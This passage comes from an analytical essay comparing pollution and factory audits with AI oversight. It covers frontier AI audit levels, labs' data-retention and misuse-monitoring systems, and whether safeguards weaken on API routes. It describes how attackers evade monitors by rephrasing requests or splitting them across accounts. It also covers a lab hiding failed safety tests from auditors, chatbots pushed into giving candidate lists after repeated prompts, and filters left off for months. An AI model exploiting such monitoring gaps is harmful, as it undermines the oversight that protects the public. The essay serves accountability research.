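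1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter earned $800 and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

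Near the end, the engineers also visited some plants under the old rules. The auditors of these plants had no warning that anyone might check their work. They had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
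| Readings for all pollutants that auditors wrongly put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors who invented a reading apparently chose one that would pass but was not low enough to look suspicious.

Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the reform changed how auditing firms behaved rather than just attracting more honest ones.

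Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four parts separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it probably wasn't enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements cost an auditor about $520 more per plant than making them up, while the gap between the best and worst pay was only $350. Auditors probably also feared that the regulator would strike them off, a threat that became more believable once somebody was checking their readings.

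### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. J-PAL, a research network that several of these researchers belong to, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

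Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, at about 60% under the new rules and 57% under the old.

The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains this. When it found a plant exceeding the limit more than tenfold, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half. Plants cleaned up when they expected an honest report to lead to a serious penalty.

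Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that two years may be too short to judge the reform, because the engineers could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted much of the design. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random since 2015, and plants pay a fixed fee. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits that companies assign to auditors directly, so some companies may still be able to choose their auditor. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary on the legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

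### Which inspectors report more violations

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied inspectors who check factories for foreign brands. They used 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The average inspection found 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. They compared inspections of the same factory to see what difference the inspectors made.

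| Feature of the inspection | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| At least one inspector had been there before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained inspector had taken one more training course | about 2% more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |

Inspectors with more years in the job also reported more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Having a graduate degree made no clear difference. Inspectors found slightly more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, but the gap could be due to chance.

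Nobody repeated these inspections, so a lower count could mean that the factory had improved. Improvement is unlikely to explain most of the pattern, because the auditing company chose its teams mainly by language and availability, and the comparison accounts for how many times a factory had been inspected.

The effect of who paid looks small next to the results from Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. This may be because the brands nearly always decided which factories to inspect and who would pay, so a factory that paid had usually not picked its inspector. If so, letting a company choose its auditor may do more damage than making it pay for the audit.

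### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 20 August 2012, the Italian company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under SA8000, a standard for safe and decent working conditions. The factory burned down on 11 September. *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reports at least 262 deaths, while *Q & A* (2012), by Social Accountability International, the organisation behind the standard, reports nearly 300. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows.

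RINA says the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed in between. A man who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, that fire extinguishers appeared only on the days auditors came. Both accounts could be true, because an inspector sees only what the factory looks like on the day of the audit.

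The factory's main customer, the German discount retailer KiK, had also relied on audits. KiK says in *Factory Fire in Karachi* that an independent firm checked the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety problems remained on its list. This suggests that audits can fail even when the inspected company isn't in charge of them. KiK had its own reasons to want a safe supplier, but its auditors either missed the danger or inspected the factory before it changed.

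The cause of the fire is disputed. Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* quotes a former industry leader who blamed sabotage and a labour campaigner who said the exits and windows were sealed. Even if the fire was arson, sealed exits would help explain why so many people died.

Responsibility for the certificate was also divided among four organizations. Social Accountability International owned the standard, a related body supervised the certifiers, RINA issued the certificate, and one of RINA's subcontractors carried out the audit. After the fire, the owners' lawyer cited the certificate as proof that they had run a model business.

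### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check labs' claims about safety and security. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | What an auditor could conclude | Is it possible yet? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Whether a particular AI system seems to have the properties the lab claims, if the lab's information is reliable | Yes; the best current audits reach it |
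| AAL-2 | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with more access to its records and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading labs |
| AAL-3 | The same kind of judgement, with fewer assumptions and wider coverage | No |
| AAL-4 | That the lab has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

The audit's assurance level matters if a lab runs ten safety tests and gives the auditor only the eight that went well. An AAL-1 auditor might never learn about the other two. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to find them in internal records or hear about them from staff, but only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the lab had hidden something serious.

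Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the underlying facts change, for example when a lab releases a new model. Automated checks would track the parts that change fastest. A company would find it harder to use a lapsed certificate as a defence after a disaster.

They don't expect labs to accept demanding audits without outside incentives. Governments could require audits from labs that want public contracts, especially in health and defence. Governments could also require those labs to carry insurance that explicitly covers harm from AI, and could decide whether insurers may exclude such harm from ordinary policies. Insurers have good reason to want honest audits, because they pay when something goes wrong. But they pay only for harm the lab is liable for, so insurance alone would do little for the defrauded pensioner.

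To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose a body to supervise them, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a lab, and they want standard contracts that stop labs from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The contracts and the changes to pay are especially important because Gujarat already had licensing, rotation and a threat to strike off dishonest auditors, yet auditors still wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

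Several of the paper's 48 contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain business if governments adopted the plan. That is a good reason to want somebody else to check the auditors, though not to reject the plan.

The proposal is about labs, so it leaves much of the supply chain unexamined. Neumann and Singh point out that audits usually test either a model by itself or a finished product from the outside. Even an excellent audit of a lab would reveal little about the instructions and filters that an accounting software company adds to the lab's model.

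### Certificates that AI intermediaries hold

Many of the companies between labs and users advertise security certificates. The three most relevant here cover the following:

| Certificate | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 | How a company protects the systems and data it handles for customers. A Type I report covers one date, while a Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period of months |
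| ISO 27001 | Whether a company has a sound system for managing information security |
| ISO 42001 | Whether a company has a sound system for managing AI, including ways to assess its risks and its effects on people |

SOC 2 is a report, though companies often call it a certificate. None of the three requires the auditor to question a model and score its answers. ISO 42001 comes closest because the company has to decide how it will test its AI systems, but the auditor checks this process and doesn't repeat the tests. An accounting software company could hold all three while its assistant misread tax deadlines or helped a fraudster write to pensioners.

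SOC 2 and ISO 27001 mainly guard against buyer harm, such as leaked data.

Even on security, a certificate guarantees less than it may seem to. LiteLLM is a tool that lets developers send requests to many labs' models through one interface. According to TechInformed, its website advertised ISO 27001 certification and a Type II SOC 2 report. In March 2026, malware got into the software. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) reports that a user discovered it, probably within hours, after a bug in the malware shut down his computer.

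LiteLLM had obtained its certificates with the help of Delve, a start-up that prepares companies for audits. In *Delve*, published a few days before the attack came to light, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the start-up of inventing evidence and writing conclusions for auditors to approve. The company denied this, saying that independent, licensed auditors issued every final report. It later offered its customers free repeat audits.

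An anonymous accusation is weak evidence, and the malware doesn't show that LiteLLM's certificates were false, since attackers sometimes get into well-run companies. Delve's own account is more useful. Delve said customers could bring their own auditor or use one from its network. An auditor who wants more work from those customers, or from Delve, has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had under the old rules.

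### A Gujarat audit for an AI reseller

The Gujarat design could work roughly as follows for a reseller that buys access to three labs' models and sells it to 2,000 software developers.

| In Gujarat | For the reseller |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | A regulator, or a body independent of the labs and resellers, draws an auditor from an approved list |
| A central fund paid a flat fee | Every reseller pays into a fund, which pays the auditor |
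| Engineers repeated 20% of the readings | A second team repeats a fifth of the tests within days |
| Accurate auditors earned more | Auditors earn more if the second team gets similar results |
| The regulator could close a plant | A regulator can fine the reseller, or the labs agree to stop supplying it |

The reseller can pay for the audit, as plants in Gujarat now do, as long as it doesn't choose the auditor. It would be better for the lab to choose than the reseller, because the lab has a reputation to protect. But the lab also earns fees from the reseller, and might prefer not to learn about a problem that would force it to close the reseller's account.

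The auditor would need records of:

- who the reseller's customers are and what they use the models for
- which model and version answered each request, and which instructions and filters the reseller had added
- how many tokens the reseller bought from each lab, and how many it sold under each model's name
- complaints, blocked requests and closed accounts, and what the reseller did about them

An auditor could use the token counts to catch a reseller that swaps in a cheaper model. If the reseller sold 100 billion tokens under a lab's name but the lab had billed it for only 60 billion, it would have to explain the other 40 billion. Some might be stored answers that it had sold more than once. The auditor should get the billing figure from the lab, because the reseller could alter its own copy.

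Records of what users wrote are harder to get, because some customers insist that suppliers keep no copy of their requests. The auditor can still send test requests and check the responses. These requests should come unannounced from ordinary customer accounts. Otherwise, the reseller could switch on its best filters for the auditor, much as the Karachi factory reportedly set out its fire extinguishers for inspectors.

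A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the second team should compare rates instead of single answers. Suppose the auditor sends 500 dangerous requests and reports that the model answered 10 of them, or 2%. If the second team sends 500 similar requests and gets 15 answers, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it gets 45, either the auditor's report was wrong or the reseller changed something between the two tests. Daily records of which model was running would help determine the cause.

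Audits would still need consequences. In Gujarat, honest audit reports reduced pollution mainly at plants that expected severe penalties. A reseller that expects only a warning letter may do nothing. Publishing audit results added pressure on Cambodian factories, and it would add some on resellers, at least those whose customers care about safety.

The worst resellers would also try to avoid an audit. About three in ten of the Gujarat plants filed no report in a given year, despite the threat of closure, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among them. Labs could refuse to supply any reseller that hadn't passed an audit, but they wouldn't know to require one from an unofficial reseller that buys access through ordinary accounts.

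## What enterprise buyers ask labs for

Business buyers can put strong pressure on a lab because they can take their business elsewhere, but whether that protects anyone else depends on what they ask for. Customers who won't let suppliers store their requests make it harder for labs to detect misuse and for auditors to check resellers.

### Whose harm costs a company business

Economists have estimated reputational penalties from how far a company's share price falls when news of its misconduct comes out. Suppose a regulator fines a company £2 million. The company was worth £1 billion, and its shares fall 2% more than the wider market's movement would explain. That extra fall costs shareholders £20 million. The fine accounts for £2 million of this, and the other £18 million is an estimate of the future profit that investors expect the company to lose because of the damage to its reputation.

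*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) applied this method to a few dozen penalties announced by the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, and by the London Stock Exchange. The regulator normally kept an investigation secret until it announced the penalty, so investors got the news all at once. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. But the loss was measurable only when a firm had wronged its customers or investors, not when it had harmed third parties.

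Pollution mostly harms people who never bought anything from the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) studied several hundred violations by companies listed on US stock markets. Share prices fell by about as much as the fines, damages and clean-up costs would explain. The paper concluded that most of the punishment for polluting comes from the law and little from damage to reputation.

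The difference makes sense from the customer's side. Someone who learns that her bank has been overcharging people has reason to fear the same treatment and may move her account. People like the pensioner, who live beside a leaking chemical plant, aren't its customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. The factory that buys the chemicals still gets the same product at the same price, so it would have to give something up to punish the plant on their behalf.

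Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can misjudge how customers will react. The British study also had only a few dozen penalties to examine, and fewer for each type of victim, so it could have missed a modest reputational loss from harming outsiders. Still, the two studies covered different countries and industries and reached similar conclusions. If AI buyers behave similarly, they will press labs hard about leaks of their own data and much less about crimes against strangers. These two concerns conflicted in a 2026 dispute over Anthropic's records.

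### The 30-day rule

Banks, hospitals and law firms often want zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps no copy of a customer's requests or the model's answers. Anthropic stopped offering this term for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, and required 30 days' retention on every platform. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, this requirement overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements. Customers who wanted zero retention had to stay with older models.

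Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that a monitoring system can detect some attacks only by looking at many requests together. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, or split an espionage campaign into many harmless-looking tasks.

The extra requests can make attackers much easier to detect. Suppose a filter marks one in 200 of an innocent customer's requests as slightly suspicious, and one in 20 of an attacker's. A single marked request proves little. But if each account sends 400 requests in a month, the innocent customer will have about two marked and the attacker about 20. Flagging every account with ten or more would catch over 99% of such attackers and fewer than one in 20,000 innocent customers.

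If the lab kept only the count and deleted the text, it couldn't tell that 300 requests were versions of the same one, or recheck old requests after learning about a new kind of attack. The system also has to compare accounts, because an attacker could split the work among ten of them, each of which would make about two suspicious requests and look innocent.

By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the records. A small group of approved reviewers could look at a conversation in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system had flagged it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each review. Anthropic deleted the rest after 30 days unless the law required it to keep them.

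### What customers objected to

Many businesses had bought Claude through Amazon's Bedrock because Bedrock kept their text inside Amazon's systems. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that to use Fable 5, customers had to switch on a setting that sent their requests and the model's answers to Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that this removed the main reason to use Bedrock. He also complained that Amazon publicised the new setting but not the control that let a company's security team block it.

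The practical problems were worst in regulated industries. US hospitals need a particular kind of contract with any company that handles their patients' data, and some had one with Amazon but not with Anthropic. A German user wrote that the rule would be a "deal breaker" for his company, and probably for many others in Europe. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that even Microsoft, which sells Claude through its own cloud, restricted its staff's use of the new models.

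A hospital that refuses to let a lab keep its records protects its patients as well as itself, though they have no contract with the lab and may not know that the hospital uses AI. The bookkeeper's client also benefits if her firm insists that nobody store his tax letter. Business buyers protect these people because the law and their own customers hold them responsible for keeping the data private. But nobody holds a hospital responsible when another of Anthropic's customers defrauds a stranger.

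On 12 June, three days after the launch, Amazon announced that Anthropic had asked it to cut off every user's access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Amazon attributed the request to a US government export control directive, not to the complaints about data.

### The labs offer a different arrangement

OpenAI responded to the complaints first. On 19 August, it published *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed a system called Private Safety Processing and promised to keep offering zero data retention. It noted that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. It didn't name Anthropic, but the comparison was easy to draw. Retention was a safeguard meant to catch people who harm outsiders, and OpenAI had made not requiring it a selling point.

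Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company worked with more than 100 customers and talked to every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The company found that most customers accepted the need for monitoring, but those in regulated industries wanted their own staff to do any reading of the monitored material. Some material, such as legal advice or drug-safety reports, is off limits to outsiders.

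Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works in four steps:

1. The customer's requests and Claude's answers go into storage in the customer's own cloud account, which the customer can lock with its own encryption keys.
2. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords.
3. If the systems find a worrying pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that it contains none of the text of the conversations.
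4. The customer's security staff look up the conversations in their own records and decide what to do.

A customer can choose separately whether to store the data, hold the keys and limit review to automated systems. Anthropic charges nothing for these options, though the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. The filters that check each request as it arrives keep working. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said at the June launch that when Fable 5 gets a harmful request in an area such as cybersecurity or biology, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead.

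### Who can use it, and what existed by December

Only eligible organisations can use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and applying doesn't guarantee access, according to the request form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. While they waited, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention. Customers can use this temporary option only for their own internal business applications, unless Anthropic has agreed terms that let a product's maker offer it to eligible business customers. Anthropic can also withdraw the option, for instance after misuse.

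That limit matters for white-label products. A bank whose staff use Claude to summarise contracts could get zero retention, but a company selling a writing assistant to the public would need a special agreement. Without one, the fraudster who used such an assistant to write to the pensioner would still leave records that are kept for 30 days.

Anthropic opened the new system as a public beta in late November. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could keep the records themselves. Two days later, Pogorelec listed Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's and Google's as supported, and Microsoft's as still to come. On 2 December, Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) that customers in regulated industries could also run Claude inside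 their own data centres.

Amazon had already changed its part of the arrangement. AWS's current *Data retention* documentation describes the setting that sent text to Anthropic as obsolete. For customers without zero retention, Amazon now keeps the Fable records in its own systems for up to 30 days, and its own staff do the human review that Anthropic requires. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until 31 December 2026.

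| Arrangement | Who has the records | Can systems look for patterns over time? | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule, bought from Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| 30-day rule, bought through Bedrock | Amazon | Yes | Amazon's reviewers |
| Temporary zero retention | Nobody at the lab or the cloud | No | Nobody at the lab or the cloud |
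| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | Yes | The customer's staff |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Yes | The customer's staff |

### How OpenAI's version differs

In both systems, software can read the customer's conversations but the lab's employees can't. They differ mainly in what happens after an alert. OpenAI receives a short signal with the problem's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can appeal and may choose to show OpenAI the conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement, its alerts go straight to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". The announcement mentions no equivalent signal to Anthropic.

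This matters most when the customer is the one misusing the model. If a thief uses a password stolen from a bank, the bank will want to stop him, so alerting the bank is probably enough. But when a company is using the model to defraud people, an alert sent only to that company protects nobody. OpenAI could close the company's account. Anthropic could too, if its other enforcement systems caught the company, and its eligibility checks should keep out most outright fraudsters.

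OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the records, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Its monitoring software still has to read the text, so the text must presumably be readable somewhere, even if only briefly. The promise therefore depends on how well OpenAI isolates that software from its staff. OpenAI allows human review only for images that may show child sexual abuse, which US law requires it to report.

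OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. Meanwhile, its arrangement on Bedrock was less demanding. Amazon keeps only the traffic that a filter flags for OpenAI's proprietary models there, but it keeps all traffic for Fable unless the customer has zero retention. A bank comparing the two in Amazon's marketplace would have seen that Amazon would store less of the bank's data if it used OpenAI's models. But filters don't flag an attack if each step looks harmless, so Amazon has no record of it to examine later.

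### A weaker safeguard or a better one

Anthropic's own argument supports the view that buyers weakened a safeguard. In June it said that checking requests one at a time and then deleting them wasn't enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. Yet from September it let eligible customers use the same models on those terms, and on Bedrock they could continue until the end of December. If Anthropic was right in June, this left a gap in its defences for several months, which it accepted to keep customers whose complaint was about their own data.

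The new system may also be weaker once fully in place. A company that gets an alert may ignore it, particularly if the victims are strangers and investigating would take staff from other work. A system that examines each customer's storage separately would also struggle to spot an attacker who spreads his work across accounts stolen from several companies. Anthropic describes monitoring across sessions and accounts, but doesn't say whether the system compares one customer's records with another's.

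According to Pogorelec, Amazon and Google operate the safeguards on their cloud platforms, and all the data stays in their environments. Anthropic therefore depends on the cloud provider to run a safeguard that Anthropic designed.

The June rule may instead have protected less than it seemed to. Some regulated businesses could not lawfully use the new models under it, so there were no records of their traffic to search. Those that used older models with zero retention had no monitoring across requests. If they move to the new system, more AI use will be monitored across requests than before. The Stack, a technology news site, stressed in September that customers still have to keep data that Anthropic's systems can check.

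A customer's own staff may also be better judges of an alert. If a bank employee asks Claude to find weaknesses in a payment system, an outside reviewer sees what might be the start of an attack, while the bank's security team knows whether it ordered a test. The customers who gained most from the change are large, regulated organisations that already monitor their staff. They are a less likely source of fraud than anonymous accounts paid for with stolen cards, and those accounts stay under the 30-day rule.

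These buyers also have some interest in protecting strangers from misuse of a model, because they can be targets themselves. A bank that uses Claude may be attacked by someone else who uses Claude. Pogorelec cites an operation that Anthropic described in September, which targeted about 50 organisations and used an AI agent that kept stolen passwords between sessions. A bank worried about this would want Anthropic to watch other customers closely but leave the bank's own records alone. If every large buyer negotiated for that, Anthropic would have few records of large buyers.

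The first reading is hard to dispute for the months of zero retention, but the second seems more accurate for the finished system, provided customers act on their alerts. Buyers did not ask for better protection of people like the pensioner in either case. Anthropic raised that concern in the negotiations, and the buyers contributed mainly by making it find a less intrusive way to act on it.

### What would settle the argument

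Sales figures won't show how much the retention rule cost Anthropic. Fable 5 had been on Bedrock for three days when the export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access, so weak sales that summer could be due to the rule, the suspension or both. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* later announced that the model was coming back with stronger guardrails, which may have put off some customers and attracted others.

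The September launch is no easier to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 was better at coding than its predecessor, and that Anthropic cut its charge by 75% for reusing text the model had already processed. A customer who came back in September might have done so for the better coding, the lower price or the change in data retention. Better evidence of the pressure is that Anthropic changed a rule it considered important within three months. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the changes on price and retention the launch's "big win for customers".

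A test of whether outsiders lost protection would have to measure how often each arrangement catches an attack and what happens next. Counting real cases isn't enough, because nobody can count the attacks that every system missed. Testers could instead stage attacks without warning the people who handle the alerts, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. The invented figures below show what the results might look like for 200 staged attacks under each arrangement.

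| | Lab holds the records | Zero retention | New system, if it is weaker | New system, if it is as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems flag the attack | 150 | 60 | 145 | 145 |
| Somebody stops it within a day | 140 | 55 | 60 | 138 |

The difference between 150 and 145 could easily be due to chance, so a lab that published only the first row could truthfully report that detection was as good as before. The second row would show whether customers had acted on what the system found.

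Because Anthropic is introducing the system in phases, it could compare banks that have already switched with similar banks still on zero retention, ideally after choosing at random which banks switch first. This would be fairer than comparing a bank with an anonymous start-up, which differ in too many other ways. Anthropic could also report how many confirmed cases of misuse it detected only through patterns across requests. If there were very few, the June rule was protecting fewer people than Anthropic believed, and the months without it did little harm.

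The results should separate attacks on a customer from attacks by the customer's own users, because a customer will quickly lock out a thief who has its password but may take longer to act against a paying user who is targeting pensioners.

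## Whether safeguards are weaker on less visible routes

A lab that was careful only because it wanted to avoid scandal would protect its own app best, because that is where people see its name. Its safeguards would be weaker in its API, and weaker still in products that don't mention the lab. Researchers can test for this by asking the same model the same questions through different routes. The best-known attempt, during the 2026 US midterm elections, ended in a disagreement about what the testers had measured.

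### The election test

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of how seven AI services answered voters' questions. Gardner founded Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the study. The researchers used the exact wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions as questions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample of questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were outdated or factually wrong, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

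*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) is a story for NPR, the US public radio network. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their work through an API. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers separately and found them comparable.

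If Anthropic is right, a voter who asks Claude through another company's product may get worse answers than one who uses Claude.ai. If the nonprofit is right, Claude.ai is about as unreliable as the API, and having its name on the product didn't make Anthropic more careful.

Results described as "comparable" could still reflect a real difference between the routes. Suppose Claude gets 33% of voting questions wrong through the API and 20% wrong in the app. A gap that size could easily be due to chance if each route were tested with 50 questions, but almost certainly not if each were tested with 500.

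Web search might explain a gap. Anthropic reported in April that two of its models searched the web on 92% and 95% of more than 600 test questions about the midterms. A developer building on the API can leave search out, and a model without it may not know this year's deadlines. But the nonprofit counted about ten citations per answer across the seven services, so most of the services were evidently searching. Claude's own citation count would show whether a lack of search caused its errors.

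NPR also ran a smaller test in which invented voters asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five refused at first, but after two or three prompts, four, including Claude, gave some of the voters lists of candidates. Anthropic said that Claude's lists responded to criteria in the prompts, and that it had recently changed the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve answers to such requests.

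Those instructions are part of the app. A company that builds an assistant on the API writes its own instructions, so its users don't benefit from Anthropic's change unless the company makes a similar one. This is better evidence of a gap between routes than the disputed error rates, but it doesn't show why Anthropic chose to make the change in the app.

Anthropic's published figures on election use also describe the app. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. The share about elections or voting rose above 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). These shares exclude voters who asked Claude through another company's assistant.

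### Meta's answer in 2024

Meta had used a similar defence two years earlier. Fortune (2024) reported that researchers tested five AI models, including Meta's Llama 2, on election questions, and four wrongly said that Nevada voters couldn't register in the last weeks before Election Day.

Meta said that Llama 2 was for developers and that the public would use its own product, Meta AI. When the company put the same questions to Meta AI, most answers directed users to official sources, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. When asked about developers, Meta pointed to its guide on responsible use, which didn't mention elections and warned that safeguards can make a model perform worse.

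Meta defended the product that carried its name and left other companies to rely, for their products, on a guide that didn't cover the problem. That fits the theory that labs care most about what the public can see, but a reply to a journalist is weak evidence of how a company spends its safety budget.

Anthropic's measures for the 2024 election also differed by route. It listed changes to Claude's prompts for claude.ai and audits of customer use for its API. An audit might catch a campaign using Claude to deceive voters, but it won't correct a wrong registration deadline in a customer's app.

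### Safeguards that need to know the user

Protections for children are hard to move from an app to an API. An app's owner can ask users their age and change what the model will discuss. When a talking toy sends a request, the lab sees the toymaker's account and may not know that the speaker is five. The toymaker has to add any protection that depends on the child's age, or at least tell the lab that the user is a child. Labs have rules for such products, but PIRG's tests showed how easily a developer can miss them.

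Safety tests can focus on the app too. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 for "emotional reliance", which it describes as unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. FoloToy said its toys used the same model, and a child could become just as attached to a toy. The results may still be useful to a toymaker, because the test measured the model's answers. But a toy's friendly face and name might encourage attachment in ways that a test of text answers wouldn't detect.

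### GPT-4.1 and its missing safety report

Labs usually publish a safety report, known as a system card, with a new model. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers through its API without one. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

Developers therefore had less information than usual when choosing the model. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI works in AI security, so it had a commercial interest in finding problems, but OpenAI had published no report on GPT-4.1 to compare with SplxAI's result.

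OpenAI attributed the missing GPT-4.1 report to how capable the model was, not how customers would reach it, and later offered the model to paying ChatGPT users as well. GPT-5.1 did get an addendum to an earlier system card, but it was both more advanced and available in ChatGPT, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. One missing report can't establish a pattern, so a fairer test would match every model that OpenAI has released only through its API with a ChatGPT model of similar ability, and count how many in each group got a report on the day of release.

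### A gap that outsiders couldn't find

Safeguards can also fail on a less visible route without anyone deciding to weaken them. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons didn't run on any of these conversations, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). About 50,000 people had access, and the outside firms that vetted them often did so poorly.

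The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the filters and the records of what they would have flagged, so nobody could find the suspicious conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. When Anthropic later had a model read everything the contractors had written, the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards.

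The contractors weren't customers, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats its sales channels, but it does suggest that mistakes last longer where outsiders can't look for them. Anyone with an account can check whether Claude.ai blocks a forbidden request, and somebody would probably have noticed if it had stopped doing so for eleven months. Outsiders can also test an unbranded product, but if it answers a dangerous question, they may not know which lab to tell.

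Anthropic itself disclosed the failure, and it worried mainly that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agrees that this is the right concern. He adds that if somebody claimed to have beaten the filters, there would be a good chance that they had found a route the filters didn't cover.

### Amazon's rules for each model

Buyers on Bedrock choose every model by name, so if the rules against abuse differ there, a difference in visibility is unlikely to be the reason. AWS lists the following rules:

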